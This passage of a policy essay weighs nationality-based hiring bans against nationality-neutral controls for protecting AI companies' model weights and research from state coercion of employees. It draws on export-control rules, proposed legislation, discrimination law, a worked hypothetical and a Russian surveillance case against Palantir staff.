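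Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone without US citizenship, permanent residence, refugee status, or asylum. The order therefore gave Anthropic no reason to cut off an employee like Mira, even though police can reach her parents in an afternoon. But a Canadian on a work visa whose family has never left Toronto would have lost access. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the Saudi engineer charged over the recording device at OpenAI, is a US permanent resident, according to Key4biz, so a similar order at his company would not have applied to him.

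### Deemed exports

Lutnick's letter used the concept of a "deemed export", which is much older than today's AI. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian technology with military uses, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's country, and may need a license. If an engineer in San Jose explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese coworker, that counts as an export to China.

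The regulations generally classify a person by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A researcher who left China and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, even if his parents still live in Shanghai.

It is unsettled whether these rules cover models at all. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control access over the internet, which is how companies mostly offer their models, and lawyers writing for Mondaq called it novel to treat access to a model as an export. But a model's answers may contain controlled information even if access to the model is not an export. Before a release, employees ask the model about biological weapons to find out how much it would reveal, and the employee running the test receives any controlled information in the answers.

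Licenses are slow to get. Each application covers one person and includes a resume, and the employee has to stay away from the controlled work while officials consider it. Nationals of some partner countries can see certain technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The US government's policy is to deny licenses for Chinese nationals to access military technology, which is regulated separately.

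### Technology control plans

Defense contractors and chip makers have employed foreign engineers under these rules for decades. To comply, they write technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects these plans to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

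Khawam and Schnabel want every AI company with foreign staff who might see controlled information to have such a plan. An AI company would have to change the usual plan in one respect, by logging what people ask its internal model and what the model answers. A contractor can log who opened a drawing, but an internal model can produce controlled information that nobody has stored anywhere.

Their plan uses graded vetting of contacts and conduct, based on arms-export rules. For the few people who could move raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards, they would add a detailed questionnaire, continuous checks and the official security-clearance guidelines, which include foreign influence and financial vulnerability as factors. The SL5 draft has similar tiers.

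This review is fairer than a ban because two people with the same passport can get different results. Suppose one of Mira's colleagues flies home every year and owns an apartment there, while another holds the same citizenship but has her whole family in Seattle. Only the first would need a closer look. But reviewers would still count Mira's Sunday calls against her, and they can't predict whether police will knock on anyone's door next month.

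The plan also doesn't eliminate nationality restrictions entirely. Khawam and Schnabel accept that companies may have to exclude Chinese nationals from some weapons-related testing, because a license for them is so unlikely. They would limit this exclusion to work designed to draw out weapons-related information from the model, and would not restrict ordinary use.

### What the presidential memorandum offers

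A week before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). He gave the defense and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, running joint security tests, improving protection for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting".

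Those four words are the memorandum's only mention of vetting. It doesn't specify which employees the government would check, what the government would look for, or whether nationality would count. It also gives employees no enforceable rights.

Government help with vetting could still be valuable, since officials may know that a friendly consultant works for a foreign service and a company has no way to find out. It could also avoid a legal obstacle in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must tell the candidate, get written permission and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not read a counterintelligence assessment. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government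 keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. They also suggest that Congress override the California rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI roles.

Employees can't correct mistakes that are kept secret from them. For example, a database might mix up Mira's record with that of a woman of the same name who works for a military institute. People who lose a security clearance can usually see at least a summary of the reasons and appeal the decision. The partnerships should give AI staff the same rights.

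Trump did not name the FBI among the agencies that must form the partnerships, although it is the agency Mira would call. In early November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force to protect American companies from foreign spying, according to Key4biz. The administration had earlier dissolved a Biden-era strike force against technology theft that had brought criminal charges in 25 cases by the end of 2024. Catching more of the people who threaten employees would help staff of every nationality, but neither the memorandum nor Key4biz's report on the task force mentions help for relatives abroad.

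### The case for exclusion

One argument for a nationality ban is that a government can pressure its own citizens more easily than other people, because it knows who they are, issues their passports, and often governs the place where their parents live. Access controls can't stop a researcher from describing a training method over dinner. Nationality is also much easier to check than a researcher's account of a threat abroad. Supporters of a ban could add that it protects the people it excludes, because a government has little reason to threaten a researcher who knows no secrets.

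Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee also point to China's National Intelligence Law, which they say requires Chinese citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services when asked. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher who was 90 percent sure that the AI companies had Chinese spies, has called for mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

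The law matters less than it seems to when a researcher is in San Francisco, because Chinese officials can't arrest her there for refusing. They still need some way to pressure her, and they could pressure a naturalized American just as well through her parents in China.

In March 2025, Cotton and Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act. It would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from visiting or working at the Energy Department's national laboratories without a waiver, according to *Cotton, Colleagues* (2025), a release from the Office of Senator Tom Cotton. Some of these laboratories do AI research. NTD's *US Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Ban Chinese Researchers From National Labs* reports that the ban would not affect US citizens or permanent residents.

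A narrower version is already law. Since April 2025, citizens of the first four of those countries have needed a waiver to enter the non-public areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Ambrose (2024) reports that this law, too, exempts US citizens and permanent residents. According to the legal text on CustomsMobile, to grant a waiver the energy secretary must certify to Congress at least 30 days ahead that admitting the person serves national security.

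The GATE Act would affect many more people. In a June 2026 letter, Cotton and Lee counted roughly 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs for Chinese nationals at the national laboratories in fiscal 2025, according to IANS's *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026). The senators called these numbers "systemic exposure", but they measure access, and the published account of the letter gives no figure for how many people misused that access or were coerced.

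Lee's office said in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026) that Democrats were blocking the bill in committee. Representative Pat Harrigan, who sponsors a House version introduced in August, told the Washington Free Beacon that countries trying to steal American technology "should not have routine access to the facilities developing it". The bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it, and Democrats will have majorities in the next Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

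The exemption for permanent residents is hard to reconcile with an argument about coercion through relatives, because a researcher with a green card may still have parents abroad. The Los Angeles Times describes two of the most damaging Chinese espionage cases in California. Dongfan Chung, a space shuttle engineer, kept more than 250,000 pages of documents at home, and Chi Mak gave China submarine technology. Both were naturalized US citizens, so a ban based on citizenship would not have covered them. As far as is known, neither was coerced.

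### A company of 5,000

Suppose an AI company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,500 are nationals of one authoritarian state. That state has coerced ten employees, eight of them its own nationals, and the company doesn't know who the ten are. If the company dismisses all 1,500 nationals, it removes eight coerced employees and 1,492 others, and two coerced employees remain.

Nationality predicts coercion in this company. About one national in 190 is under coercion, compared with one in 1,750 of the other employees, so a national is more than nine times as likely to be a victim. Yet 99.5 percent of the people the company dismisses are not victims. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

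| Assumption | Coerced people removed | Others removed | Coerced people missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coerced, eight of them nationals | 8 | 1,492 | 2 |
| Ten coerced, all nationals | 10 | 1,490 | 0 |
| Ten coerced, five of them nationals | 5 | 1,495 | 5 |
| Ten coerced, three of them nationals (no link with nationality) | 3 | 1,497 | 7 |
| 100 coerced, 80 of them nationals | 80 | 1,420 | 20 |
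| Ban covers only 100 sensitive posts, held by 30 nationals; five holders coerced, four of them nationals | 4 | 26 | 1 |

Even if every coerced person is a national, the company removes 149 people who are not coerced for each one who is. The ban does much better in the last row, where that number falls to between six and seven. A state would probably concentrate on the people with the most access, so supporters of exclusion should argue for this version. The 26 people removed could also stay at the company and do other work.

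The company could ban people based on where their relatives live. Suppose 1,000 of the nationals and 400 US citizens have close relatives in that state, and nine of the ten coerced people are among these 1,400. The ban would remove those nine and 1,391 others, and miss the tenth. It would be slightly more accurate than the passport test, but Mira would lose her job.

The number of coerced staff would not simply fall by eight, either. If the company replaced all 1,500 people and the state coerced the newcomers at the same rate as the other employees, the number would rise from two to about three. If the state also redirected its effort and coerced four more people of other nationalities, it would be about seven.

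A nationality-neutral control leaves all ten coerced people in their jobs but limits what they can do. If each tries once to copy the weights and two-person control stops 90 percent of attempts, about one theft will succeed. The company that relied on the ban alone would still have two coerced people, each of whom could succeed.

The result is less clear for research knowledge. If all 5,000 employees know the company's best training method, the ban reduces the number of coerced people who know it from ten to two. Telling only 40 employees, whatever their nationality, reduces the expected number to 10 × 40/5,000, or 0.08. But that assumes the state picks its victims at random. If it had identified the 40, it would target them, and the last row of the table would apply again.

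All these numbers are invented, and no AI company has published real ones. Whether nationality-neutral defenses suffice depends mostly on how many people a state has coerced and how concentrated they are in sensitive posts. A government is more likely than an employer to know both.

### What the Palantir case shows about nationality

The alleged surveillance of Palantir's staff in 2026 did not depend on where their relatives lived. Prosecutors say that Igor Diu's handlers recruited him through Telegram and told him he was working for "the Motherland". He crossed into the United States from Mexico in the summer. His handlers allegedly had him sit in a coffee shop near Palantir's office in Palo Alto, photograph employees' screens and set up his own laptop so that they could try to break into the employees' laptops.

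In September he followed an employee's car for about 30 miles, stopping only after she called 911 and drove toward a police station, according to The Insider. Investigators later found ten handwritten addresses and linked at least five to employees' homes, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Prosecutors charged him with acting and conspiring to act as a foreign agent, interstate stalking and identity-document fraud, according to Engadget's *DOJ accuses Russian national of spying on and harassing Palantir employees*.

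The US attorney said that Russia had targeted the employees because their company was helping Ukraine. The press accounts don't include the woman's nationality, but it hardly matters, since a stranger who follows someone home can frighten a person of any nationality. If Palantir had refused to hire Russians, she would have been in the same danger. Diu did not work there, so the company could not have screened him out either.

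If the allegations are true, she belongs with the two people in the invented company whom the ban misses. But one case can't show how large that group is, and the prosecutors describe intimidation without alleging that anyone demanded secrets from her. Russia's agents also had to send a man across the world with a false passport and about $18,000 in cash, and risk his being caught by police, as he was. Sending two officers to a house in Russia costs almost nothing. A state can threaten anyone, but the supporters of exclusion are right that it can threaten its own citizens' families more easily.

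A phone call and a police station helped the woman. Her company could also help its staff remove their home addresses from the internet.

### Discrimination law

An American company that banned one nationality on its own initiative would take a serious legal risk. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race or national origin. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a rule against hiring noncitizens breaks this law only if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Farah treated all noncitizens alike, and most of its workers had Mexican ancestry. A company that hired Canadians and Germans but turned away Chinese citizens would have a much weaker defense.

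The Immigration and Nationality Act separately forbids most employers from discriminating by citizenship status against US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents. Workers on H-1B visas do not have this protection, but they can still file complaints of national-origin discrimination. Some courts also read Section 1981, a civil-rights law dating from 1866, as protecting noncitizens from discrimination by private employers.

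Both main laws allow exceptions for national security. Title VII lets an employer turn away someone who fails a security requirement imposed by a statute or executive order. The immigration law allows citizenship rules that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. Neither exception covers a company acting only on its own fear of spies. Lutnick's order gave Anthropic a legal reason to keep foreign staff away from two models, but it did not require the company to dismiss anyone.

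Employers have faced legal trouble for assuming that export law restricts hiring more than it does. In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that the company had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying by wrongly claiming that export rules let it hire only citizens and permanent residents. The department dropped the case in February 2025, so no court decided whether SpaceX had broken the law. AI companies that copied the aerospace hiring practices Coxon admires could face a similar suit.

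Rules that apply to everyone can also violate Title VII if they fall much harder on people of one national origin and the employer can't show that the job requires them. A rule removing everyone with parents in an authoritarian state would be an obvious example. Graded vetting is safer when the company can explain why a role requires each question. A two-person rule for copying weights carries little of this risk because it burdens Mira and her colleague from Ohio equally.

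### The loss of talent

Khawam and Schnabel cite the think tank MacroPolo for a more recent figure than the 2023 count of researchers born or educated abroad. They write that 38 percent of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including one held in 2024, earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. World Journal applied the same percentage to a narrower group, so the 38 percent figure is best treated as approximate. Khawam and Schnabel also write that 72 percent of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions, which seems high given how many AI laboratories China has.

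These figures overstate how many people a ban would remove, since some researchers educated in China have become American citizens or permanent residents. No AI company publishes the nationalities of its staff. But even a ban limited to Chinese nationals on visas would cut into the group these companies hire from most heavily. China is ready to employ the people they turn away. Its government recruits researchers through programs such as Qiming, and Xi Jinping has set a goal of gaining an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035.

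A ban could also spread the knowledge it is supposed to protect. The Federation of American Scientists argues that when the government denies a scientist a research grant on security grounds, the scientist still has the idea and now has a reason to look for money elsewhere, perhaps from a hostile government.

The invented company shows how large this effect could be. If one in ten of the 1,492 uncoerced people it dismissed went to work for a laboratory in their home state, about 149 researchers would take what they knew with them, compared with the eight the state had coerced. Contracts and trade-secret law would restrain some of the 149, but an American court has little power over an engineer in Beijing. A ban on new hires would avoid this leak, because people who never joined have no company secrets to take. The company would still go without their work, and a rival might gain it.

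### How far neutral controls go

For model weights, controls that ignore nationality could be enough. A custodian who refuses a request stops Mira whether she acts from fear or greed, and stops her colleague from Ohio too. Victor Shih's call for neutral policies is easiest to defend here. But the controls have to exist, and no AI company has shown publicly that it can withstand a state that targets its insiders. A company that has not yet built these controls could now give fewer people access to the full weights, choosing those people by role.

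Neutrality is a mistake if it means never asking where people's relatives live. A company that doesn't know this can't offer those relatives help or limit how many custodians have family under the same government. A company can ask every custodian, including Americans, the same questions without keeping a list of suspect countries.

Nationality-neutral controls are not enough to protect research knowledge, because anyone who knows an idea can still be coerced into revealing it. Excluding some nationalities would reduce the risk further in the few posts where one person knows most of a training recipe. Even for those posts, reviewing each person individually is better than a rule based on passports, because such a rule doesn't account for where a person's parents live.

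A ban may also discourage people from reporting threats. If it covered only sensitive posts, most of the 1,500 nationals would stay at the company, knowing that it regards their families as a reason for distrust. If three of the eight coerced nationals would report the threat under a neutral policy but only one would under the ban, the ban would leave two more people being coerced without the company's knowledge. Nobody has measured this effect. A government considering a ban could test for it first by asking staff at the weapons laboratories whether they have become less willing to report threats since April 2025.
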